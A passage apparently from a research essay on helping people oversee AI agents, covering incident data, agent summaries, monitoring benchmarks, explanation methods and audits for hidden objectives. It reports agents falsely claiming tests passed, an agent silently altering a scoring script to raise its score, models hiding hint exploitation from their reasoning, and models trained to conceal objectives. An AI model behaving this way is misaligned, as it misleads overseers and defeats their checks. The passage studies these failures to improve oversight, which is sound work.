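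A fuller account of the results, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that awareness was *higher*, and workload lower, when the computer made the choices. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best in normal conditions but recovered worse after a failure. Coding agents also carry out the actions, usually along with much of the other work. The experiment used students and short trials of a simple game, so it shows only that the effect depends on what people delegate, not how large it would be for agents.

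### Why the counts cannot set design priorities

The incident counts don't justify putting 70% of the design effort into helping overseers notice things, mainly because a failure at perception hides any failure that would have come after it. If an overseer never learns of the new scoring rule, we can't tell from the incident whether they would have understood it.

The coding rules add to the problem. Schulz and colleagues counted only the most basic error when a case involved linked errors at several levels. If nobody had connected a patient's oxygen monitor and a doctor then failed to realize that the patient was short of oxygen, they coded the case as a perception error. Sandhåland and colleagues counted only the error closest in time to the collision. Both rules are reasonable ways to avoid counting an incident twice, but we can't tell from either study's counts how often comprehension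 would have failed if perception had succeeded.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a metric changes for 1,000 users. Of these, 700 never notice, and 200 of the 300 who do notice misunderstand how the change affects the comparison with last week's score. The incident reports would then contain 700 failures of perception and 200 of comprehension. If a designer made the change impossible to miss, and the newly informed users misunderstood it at the same two-thirds rate, incidents would fall from 900 to 667, a reduction of 26%. A designer relying on the incident reports might expect them to fall to 200, a reduction of 78%.

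To make this calculation for a real system, the designer would need to know how many of the users who noticed the change also understood it. Incident reports can't provide this, because people who notice a change, understand it and deal with it have no incident to report.

The level is also hard to judge consistently. The two experts who coded the hospital reports initially agreed in 90% of cases on whether awareness had failed, but in only 67% on the level. Their kappa for the level was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cases they disagreed about could easily change the balance between 47% and 39%. Roberts's coders did better. After training together on one part of the Deepwater Horizon record, they reached a kappa of 0.74 on a separate part that two people coded.

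The reports have further problems. People choose whether to submit a voluntary report, so Endsley and Rodgers warn against treating the controllers' incidents as representative. Investigators often rely on interviews after the event, when everyone knows which reading mattered and it is easy to forget how many others the person was dealing with. In the Deepwater Horizon case, several key people had died, so the researchers had to infer their thoughts from survivors' accounts. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that airline accident reports call the crew's monitoring "inadequate" or "insufficient", although little research has looked at how crews share the monitoring. Without knowing what crews do on uneventful flights, it is hard to say whether a crew that crashed monitored any worse than usual.

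Some critics go further and argue that "loss of situation awareness" explains nothing. John Flach made this argument in 1995, and Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a similar one in 2004. They object that the explanation is circular, because the investigator says the crew did the wrong thing because they had lost awareness, then cites the wrong action as evidence that they had lost it. The ship study is open to this criticism, because Sandhåland and colleagues write that the officers' assessment of the situation was inadequate "as judged by the subsequent collisions".

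Endsley replied to her critics in 2015 that they had misunderstood her model, for example by treating the three levels as a fixed sequence. The best answer to the charge of circularity is to measure awareness separately from the outcome, as the experiment with the boxes did. The claim that awareness affects performance could then turn out false, so it is not circular. This answer defends the concept but not the incident counts, which are mostly based on inferring what people knew from what they did.

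The counts still support the weaker conclusion that trained people in several different jobs often missed information that was in front of them. A designer shouldn't assume that overseers have seen something just because it was on the screen. Designers have to test their own systems to find out how far making information more visible would reduce mistakes.

### What carries over to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the older findings on automation apply to today's agents, and that current designs make things worse. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, checking results and watching for side effects. Agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. Repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Over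 time, people who delegate the work may also lose the skills needed to judge it.

This position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't count errors by level. It defines situation awareness as perception and comprehension only, although the role it elsewhere gives people who approve actions includes anticipating unintended outcomes, which is projection. Its main argument seems right about perception, at least. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed hardly ever watched their agents work, the same failure to look that is so common in the incident counts.

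I would not expect the proportions to carry over, though.

Pilots and controllers train for years on a fixed set of instruments, whereas an agent's user may have no mental model of what the agent changed. In all four ship collisions that involved a failure of comprehension, investigators blamed insufficient training. Failures of comprehension may therefore make up a larger share of awareness failures among people who use agents for work they couldn't do themselves.

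Time pressure also differs. An air traffic controller has to track moving aircraft and can't pause them. Someone reviewing an agent's finished work can reread the summary or ask a question, so forgetting should matter less, and the main obstacle is the volume of material.

The taxonomy covers information that is missing, hidden, ignored, misread or forgotten, but it also needs a category for information that is clear and false. Instruments can give false readings, but an agent can also write a fluent, mistaken account of its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and on reports that concealed failures. If our agent had written "evaluation unchanged" in its summary, a user who read and believed it would have perceived the message correctly. An investigator should record this as false information from the agent,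 because otherwise the incident is likely to be recorded as the user's failure to check.

Organizations that use agents can collect better evidence than aviation had of what a person saw during an incident. For a long time, US air traffic investigators could not replay an incident as the controller had seen it. In the early 1990s, a system called SATORI made this possible by combining recorded radar data with the audio. Endsley and Rodgers used it to show 14 real errors to 20 experienced controllers, stopping each replay twice to ask about the aircraft on the screen. When workload was high, the controllers seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft to keep track of more important ones. Some of what looks like carelessness in an incident report may therefore be sensible prioritizing, and adding another notice to a busy screen could draw attention away from something else.

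An agent's trace lets the organization replay what the agent did, but to know what the overseer saw, it also has to save the summary as it appeared on the screen and record which parts the overseer opened and when. It can then ask a sample of users what the score counts, how much the program improved and what the new rule will accept, and record the answer at every level, even if an earlier answer was wrong. It should also ask about runs in which nothing went wrong, because those show how many of the people who noticed a change also understood it.

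## Explanations that help overseers notice what the AI did

A classifier produces one output, so an explanation for perception can be as short as the label on the rover's photograph. An agent takes many steps that nobody watches, and any of them may matter later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*) found a median of 59 actions per session in 5,851 recorded coding sessions. Research agents can run much longer. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Atlas*) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, two of whom had runs that could last more than 19 hours, long enough for thousands of steps.

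Overseers can't read a coding agent's output as fast as the agent writes it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about five. At those rates, an hour of an agent's output takes six to nine hours to read, so the designer has to choose which events to show.

Suppose the agent that replaced exact match with semantic similarity took 200 actions. Its user might see any of the following:

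| Design | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Full log | 200 entries, of which the edit to the scoring script is number 140 |
| Summary by the agent | "Improved how the program looks up answers. Score up from 61% to 72%. All tests pass." |
| Summary by a second model | "The agent edited four files, including the scoring script, and ran the evaluation again." |
| List of changes | Four files with 310 changed lines, 12 of them in the scoring script |
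| Flag on a consequential decision | "The score no longer counts exact matches. Keep this change?" |
| Links from claims to evidence | "Score up from 61% to 72%", with a link to each run and to the scoring code it used |

### Full logs and lists of changes

A full log works badly as an everyday display, though an investigator will need it if something goes wrong. It is complete because software records each tool call as it happens, so the agent can't leave one out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The screen listed every step, with screenshots and summaries of groups of steps. Each person ran three tasks at once, and the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna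 recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

A trace can also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Magentic-UI's trace includes the agent's own descriptions of its actions, which are less reliable than the record of what the website returned. A designer who shows a trace should make the two easy to tell apart.

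A list of changes is much shorter, and it usually comes from version control, the software that tracks edits to files, rather than from the agent. It would show our user that the scoring script had changed. The designer could improve the list with a simple rule, requiring no AI, that puts changes to tests, scoring scripts and other measures of the agent's work at the top. In our user's case, the changed metric would have appeared there.

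But the list leaves out actions that change no file, such as sending a message. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that restoring a repository does not undo a sent message. The list also leaves out what the agent didn't do. In the Magentic-UI study, most of the failed recipe searches went wrong because the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible. Participants in a later study asked to see what the agent had looked for but not found.

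### Summaries

Most people rely on the summary that the agent writes when it finishes. The summary is short, in plain language, and written by the system that was given the task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these summaries cover by matching each claim in the agent's last message to the log. A typical summary made four claims, and on average they referred to 9.4% of the actions. Another model that tried to reconstruct the log from the summary alone recovered about a fifth of it, counted by type of action.

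The 9.4% figure sounds worse than it is. The measure counts opening a file the same as replacing the scoring rule, and nobody wants to hear about every file the agent opened. It therefore doesn't show how often summaries omit something consequential. A more useful finding is that a thin summary is barely a sign of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

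Summaries were also biased towards the plan. They resembled the agent's work when it did what it had planned, but when it departed from the plan, they tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The measure is crude, because it compares only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, but the pattern was fairly strong (a correlation of 0.55). The developers described earlier who treat the plan as a record of what happened may therefore not notice their mistake even if they also read the summary.

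Some agents reported work they had not done. One reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another announced a new pull request (a proposed change for others to review) that it had not created. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. These 99 came from the claims that simple matching could not settle, so the rate of unsupported claims overall is probably lower.

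The main argument for having a second model write the summary is that it has no part in the work it describes. Shi and DiFranzo note that with a single model, the system that acts may also write the justification for its action. They looked for safeguards in 63 papers and other public documents about agents, and found that traces were clearly visible in 37 but independent checking in only four. This is weak evidence about what products do, because they chose documents rich in detail and companies may have checks they don't publish. But it suggests that developers write much more about recording an agent's actions than about checking them independently.

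A second model is independent only if it reads evidence other than the first agent's messages. If it relies on those messages, it will rephrase claims such as "All tests pass", and the user will think that two sources support them. Two signs of this failure are that the second summary never contradicts the first and that its claims trace back to the agent's messages instead of to tool results. A designer can test for it by inserting "evaluation unchanged" into a copy of the trace and checking whether the claim appears in the summary.

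Omissions are easier to detect because a program can compare the summary with the list of changes and report any file the summary doesn't cover. If the scoring script is on the list but not in the summary, the program should tell the user.

### Links from claims to evidence

Links let the user start from a short account and check the parts that matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reached this design in two steps, first asking 12 people to use three kinds of display to judge whether Magentic-UI's finished answers were correct. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants' comments also help explain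 it, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process.

The researchers then linked the checklist to the trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and some with the ordinary trace:

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
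|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the small rise in accuracy could easily be chance, and even the time saved is uncertain. The largest effect was the rise in misplaced confidence, which may have come from the study's design. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account, so it repeated the agent's mistakes, just as a second summary can repeat those in the first. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick.

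Links should therefore lead to something the agent didn't write, such as the web page, the code or the output of the test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that a claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that *verified* it. For example, the claim "All tests pass" should link to a test run. If no test was run, the display can mark the claim as unverified.

Suh and colleagues address a different problem, which is that people often don't know what to look for. In their example, an agent runs 46 experiments and writes 166 reports overnight, and adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. A researcher who doesn't know about the threshold won't ask about it. Their system, Atlas, therefore draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with links to what each one produced.

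Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file list. Both interfaces included the full transcript, but the researchers rated Atlas higher for making the agent's decisions clear and reported a lower workload with it. These ratings reflect how well the researchers felt they understood the run, and the Magentic-UI result is a good reason not to treat them as evidence that the researchers noticed more. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a related tool that uses a log to work out which results depended on which actions. Its developers have not yet tested it on very long traces, where people need it most.

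### AgentMonBench

To flag a consequential decision, something has to tell it apart from the routine ones. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to measure how well AI models do this. A model that does this job is a *monitor*. The benchmark has three tests, each with 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP** tests whether the monitor notices choices that the instructions left open. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing various programs, and left the programs alone. The monitor has to find behaviour that the document no longer covers. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of models.
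- **SilentSwap** tests whether the monitor notices code that does something different from what the document describes. Each program contains five such changes. One of the paper's illustrations is a switch from exact match to semantic similarity, the same change our coding agent made.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have had the chance to confirm, such as a cleanup that could delete saved data.

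To make each silent change, AI models picked a behaviour that the document described, changed it slightly, and wrote a new test for it. The researchers kept a change only if the program's existing tests passed before and after it, and the new test passed before it but failed after. They then put all five changes into one program and checked that each new test failed when its own change was present and passed when it was absent, regardless of the other four. Two human reviewers agreed on the description of 468 of the 500 changes.

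For example, the existing tests for our user's scoring script might check that a perfect answer gets full marks and a blank one gets none. A scorer that uses semantic similarity passes both. A test with the answer "15 March" when the reference answer is "14 March" would expose the change, but nobody had a reason to write it.

The benchmark reports nine metrics, all from 0 to 1:

| Test | Metric | What it measures |
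|---|---|---|
| **SpecGAP** | Semantic F1 | Whether the monitor found the missing requirements without reporting false ones |
| | Question quality | For the requirements it found, whether its question to the user would settle the matter |
| | Localization F1 | Whether it pointed to the right code |
| **SilentSwap** | Change correctness | Whether it fully described the old and new behaviour: 1 for all five changes, 0.5 for four, 0 for fewer |
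| | Localization correctness | Whether it identified the right piece of code: 1 for all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, 0 for fewer |
| | Localization score | How closely the lines it cited overlap with the lines that changed |
| **FeedbackTrace** | Verification point alignment | Whether it identified the right decision, its effect and what the user should confirm |
| | Evidence support score | Whether the evidence it cited proves the point |
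| | Evidence hit rate | How often it cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence |

Two other models judge the six metrics that depend on meaning, and the researchers average their scores. A program calculates localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate.

Sun and colleagues also built an aid for monitors, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program that uses no AI model cuts the code or trace into small pieces, records where each came from, and groups the pieces that belong to one behaviour. A group contains a condition, an operation and a result in code, or the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply in a trace. The program then links related groups and, for code, sets them beside the matching passages of the document. A monitor checking our scoring script might see the similarity calculation, the threshold and the resulting mark together, next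 to the document's claim of exact match. Without the graph, the monitor has to search the files itself or read the trace in order.

The table gives five of the nine metrics for six of the eight models, first without the graph and then with it:

| Monitor | SpecGAP: semantic F1 | SilentSwap: change correctness | SilentSwap: localization score | FeedbackTrace: verification point alignment | FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate |
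|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
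| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

The graph helped every model locate the silent changes, but it helped them much less in describing what had changed. Finding the code and understanding it seem to be separate problems for monitors too. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that had the graph. In roughly 70% to 80% of the failures on SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor already had the relevant code in front of it, much as some pilots looked at the mode display and still did nothing. The figure was 100% on FeedbackTrace, which is less surprising because the monitor receives the whole session.

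The scores probably understate what monitors can do now, because the models ran with reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models have since come out. But the tests also give monitors help that they wouldn't get in practice. On SilentSwap, the monitor is told that there are exactly five changes to find, and on FeedbackTrace, that the session contains a decision worth raising.

AgentMonBench measures models acting as monitors. It does not test whether people who read the monitors' findings understand more about what the agent did. Its closest evidence on human awareness is a set of five case studies in which the coding agent Codex did the same task with and without a review step that used the graph. In one, the agent found a configuration that got 90 of 120 validation examples right, against 86 for the baseline. Without the review, it reported an improvement. With the review, it discovered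 that eight of the added training examples came from the validation data, told the user, and kept the baseline. The review step also specified when Codex should check its work and what it should ask, and each version ran only once, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor that flags too much is almost as bad as one that flags too little. Sun and colleagues tested three models, using 50 examples per test with a problem worth flagging and 50 without. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 76% of the examples with a problem and 12% of those without. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the examples with a problem, but also 84% of those without.

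Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when consequential actions are rare. Suppose that two of our agent's 200 actions are consequential: the new scoring rule, and an upgrade to a library that other programs use. The monitor judges each action separately, catches 90% of the consequential ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average:

- Correct flags: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- False flags: 198 × 0.10 = 19.8
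- All flags: 1.8 + 19.8 = 21.6
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.8 ÷ 21.6 = 8.3%

The user gets about 22 flags, of which about 8% are correct. If the monitor caught every consequential action, that share would rise only to 9%. If it instead cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the user would get about four flags, and nearly half would be correct.

None of the three models reached 90% detection with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on any of the tests. Those rates are for whole programs and sessions, so we can't apply them directly to single actions, but they give no reason to think the example is too pessimistic.

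Checking all 22 flags at two minutes each would take the user about 45 minutes. After opening ten and finding no problem, the user has correctly learned that flags are usually unimportant. A user who opens only five at random has less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the one about the scoring rule, even if the monitor raised it.

People also ignore correct warnings. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers whose coding agent inserted malicious code into their work. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the code, and they reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. So reducing false alarms, though necessary, may well not be enough.

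A designer can spot this failure early because people spend less time on each flag as the weeks pass and dismiss flags without opening the evidence. The clearest sign is that they accept the work equally often whether a flag turns out to be right or false. The designer can respond by ranking the flags and showing only the top few, or by merging those that concern the same decision. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving interruptions for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, to avoid approval fatigue.

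### Following several agents at once

Developers who run several agents have the more basic perception problem of knowing which agent is doing what. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 such developers, most of whom ran two to four sessions at a time. The developers watched for spinners to stop, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

The researchers' tool, ParallelPilot, gives each task a card that shows whether the agent is running, needs attention or has finished. The card also lists the files the agent has touched and includes a one-line summary that another model writes from the log. These status flags are probably easier to get right than the flags in the previous example, because a program can often detect that an agent has stopped to ask a question without judging how much a decision matters.

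Sixteen developers each worked on two small six-task projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes for each. With the tool, they completed 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. They also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. ParallelPilot includes a planning tool that warns when two tasks would edit the same file, so the gain may not be entirely due to the dashboard.

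The study also didn't require developers to review the code, and it relied on their own ratings of how well they could follow the agents, so it can't show whether they knew what the agents had changed. Our user could see from such a card that the agent had finished and had touched the scoring script, and still think the score counts exact matches.

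## Explanations that help overseers understand why the AI did it

Suppose the user does notice the new scoring rule and asks why it is there. The question could be about the rule's significance or its cause. Endsley's second level is about significance, or what a fact means for the person's goals. Researchers in explainable AI usually mean the cause, which is whatever in the system or its input produced the behaviour. Slides on the National Academies' website make a related distinction, describing explainability as often backward-looking and focused on "why", and transparency as real-time support for everything operators need to know.

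An overseer can know why an AI took an action without understanding the action's significance. Suppose an agent replaced exact-match scoring so that reworded dates would get credit, and it accurately explains this to the user. She may still report that the program improved by 11 points, because she doesn't know how the old program scores under the new rule.

A different user might work out that the real improvement is only one or two points. He can then judge this week's work, but he doesn't know how to prevent a repeat because he doesn't know why the agent edited the scoring script. If the agent was trying to give fair credit for rewording, he could convert all dates to one format. If it was trying to raise the score, he should probably stop it from editing the script.

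Significance is usually easier to establish than the cause, because people can often work it out from outside the system. Here, they need only run a script two more times. The cause lies in a model with billions of parameters, and nobody can simply look it up. Most research has gone into explaining the cause, but a designer who has time to explain only one should probably explain the significance, at least when the user is deciding whether to accept the work.

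### Attribution and contrast

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One well-known method, LIME, uses a local linear approximation. It makes many small changes to the input, records the system's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that roughly matches the system's behaviour near the original input.

For example, suppose the new scoring rule compares the answer "Signed 15 March" with the reference "Signed 14 March". It calculates a similarity of 0.90, and anything above 0.80 counts as correct. To find out why the wrong answer passed, the software deletes one word at a time (the numbers are invented):

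| Answer | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Signed 15 March | 0.90 |
| 15 March | 0.70 |
| Signed March | 0.88 |
| Signed 15 | 0.50 |

If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, this formula fits all four results:

similarity ≈ 0.28 + 0.20 × "Signed" + 0.02 × "15" + 0.40 × "March"

The user learns that the scoring rule depends heavily on the month and hardly at all on the day, and the day is what makes the answer wrong.

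But the formula holds only near the original answer. For "15" alone it predicts 0.30, but the real similarity could easily be 0.05. When there are more variants than unknowns, a formula of this kind usually can't fit them all, so LIME uses the best overall fit, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original answer. The result also depends on the kind of change. Deleting "15" lowers the similarity by 0.02, but replacing it with "14" raises it by 0.10, because the answer is then identical to the reference.

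A contrastive explanation says why the AI did one thing rather than another. People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on which one. Suppose an AI replaced exact match in a scoring script. If the user wants to know why it didn't convert the dates instead, the AI might explain that many correct answers differed in more than their dates. If the user wants to know why it didn't ask first, the AI might explain that nothing in the request ruled out changing the script. If the designer guesses the wrong alternative, the explanation will be true but won't answer the user's question.

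Some planning systems can work out the contrast between their plan and an alternative. The user proposes the alternative, and the software builds it into a new plan and shows that this plan scores worse or breaks a constraint. A language model asked for a contrast doesn't do this calculation. It writes a reply as it would to any other question, so somebody has to check the reply separately.

### Describing the system's goals

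For systems that choose actions to maximize a reward, an explanation can describe the reward function, the formula that scores outcomes. Suppose the planetary rover gets 10 points for sampling clay and 3 for sampling basalt, and loses 2 for each hour of driving. Clay three hours away is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and basalt half an hour away is worth 3 − 1 = 2. From these scores, the scientist can see why the rover drove past the basalt.

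Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish six ways of explaining such a function. Three describe the formula:

- show every feature and its weight;
- show only a subset of the features;
- combine features into broader ones, such as "scientific value" and "travel cost".

The other three show behaviour:

- demonstrate the best and worst routes;
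- show what the system does in situations where a wrong choice would be expensive;
- split the value of each possible action into its parts, such as +10 for clay and −6 for driving.

They also proposed four tests of whether a person has understood. The person describes how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several routes, and plans a route. The score for the first two tests is the overlap between the person's answer and the truth, divided by everything that appears in either. If the rover uses clay, basalt and driving time, and the person names clay, driving time and battery level, two of four features overlap, for a score of 0.5. (The full measure also includes how the person ranks the weights.) The score for planning a route is

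1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's route) ÷ best possible reward

A person who sends the rover to the basalt earns 2 of 4 possible points, which also scores 0.5. Testing both kinds of understanding makes sense because someone could recite the weights and still plan badly.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the reward function to work better in simple settings and demonstrations to work better in complex ones. Reward functions with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding. But showing the function directly worked well at every level of complexity, and combining features into broader ones worked better than any of the remaining approaches. Full or nearly full information came with a higher workload, while in complex settings the combined features came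 with a lower one and people rated them more favourably. A designer could therefore show the whole function when it is short and broader features when it is long.

This advice helps less with a coding agent. Engineers wrote the rover's reward formula and can display it. Developers also use rewards to train language models, but the trained model doesn't use them while it works. The closest substitutes for a formula are the agent's written instructions, which it may not follow, and its description of its goals, which may be wrong.

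### Stated reasoning and internal features

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can influence the answer. But the prompt is still part of the input, and the model can use something in the prompt without mentioning it in the reasoning. The reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

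The reasoning is different from the reply a model gives later, when the user asks why it did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that two small models had inside knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. The other model predicted that behaviour just as well. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have such knowledge. Until this is clearer, it seems safest to treat an agent's later account as a well-informed reader's interpretation of the trace.

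Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations or features.

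Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, combined the two to monitor agents just before each tool call. Their main probe estimates the probability that the next step needs a tool:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z lists the strength of each feature, w gives each feature a weight, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Another probe sorts the upcoming action into low, medium or high risk. To see which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set a few of them to zero and ran the probe again. They point out that this shows which features the *monitor* relies on, but doesn't show that the same features cause the agent's action. A probe using the raw activations predicted better, but gave auditors no labelled features to inspect.

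### Finding a fault nobody suspects

A good test of a "why" explanation is whether it exposes a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such systems. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model meant to judge bone age would learn to look for the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time. For normal models, the limit was 10%.

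They then tried three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for how much the model relies on a concept that the user names, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer. Attribution and concept scores could detect a visible cue such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but did worse when the cue was a blurred background. When the researchers assumed no knowledge of the cue, no method reliably distinguished faulty models from normal ones. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a cue in models that did not rely on it.

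People did no better when Adebayo's group asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were told about possible false cues. None of the explanations helped the others detect the fault. Among those who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a different measure and argued that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. But it compared explanation methods, and people may not notice what a method could in principle reveal.

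The more recent *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to generate the suspicions. The model reads training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program, such as one that checks for the word "never". The software keeps a pattern only if statistical tests link it to a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the software measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to give that label.

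Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten such patterns on two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which predict whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. Someone who had studied only the data would have wrongly concluded that RoBERTa relied on the other four.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports similar progress with sound. The researchers planted five false cues, and their models learned to rely on four. The method clearly identified three of these, described the fourth (wind) too vaguely, and raised no false alarms.

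These results are encouraging, but the faults were fairly simple, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting false cues a significant challenge. Neither newer experiment repeated the test with people, so Adebayo's discouraging result for unwarned users stands.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

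Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This last case most resembles the changed metric, because that agent may also have found an easy way to a higher score.

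Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment of the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. An interface that shows only the final answer may therefore hide most acknowledgments.

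These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06).

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that the rate varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. A designer therefore can't assume that a single published rate for a model applies to a coding task.

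### Searching for a hidden objective

Overseers can use an audit to investigate why a model behaves as it does overall, rather than why it gave one answer. In 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. This showed that such an audit can work, but a test with four teams and one model is too small to show which methods are worth using.

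Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the people with an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that passes the tests without solving the programming problem. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

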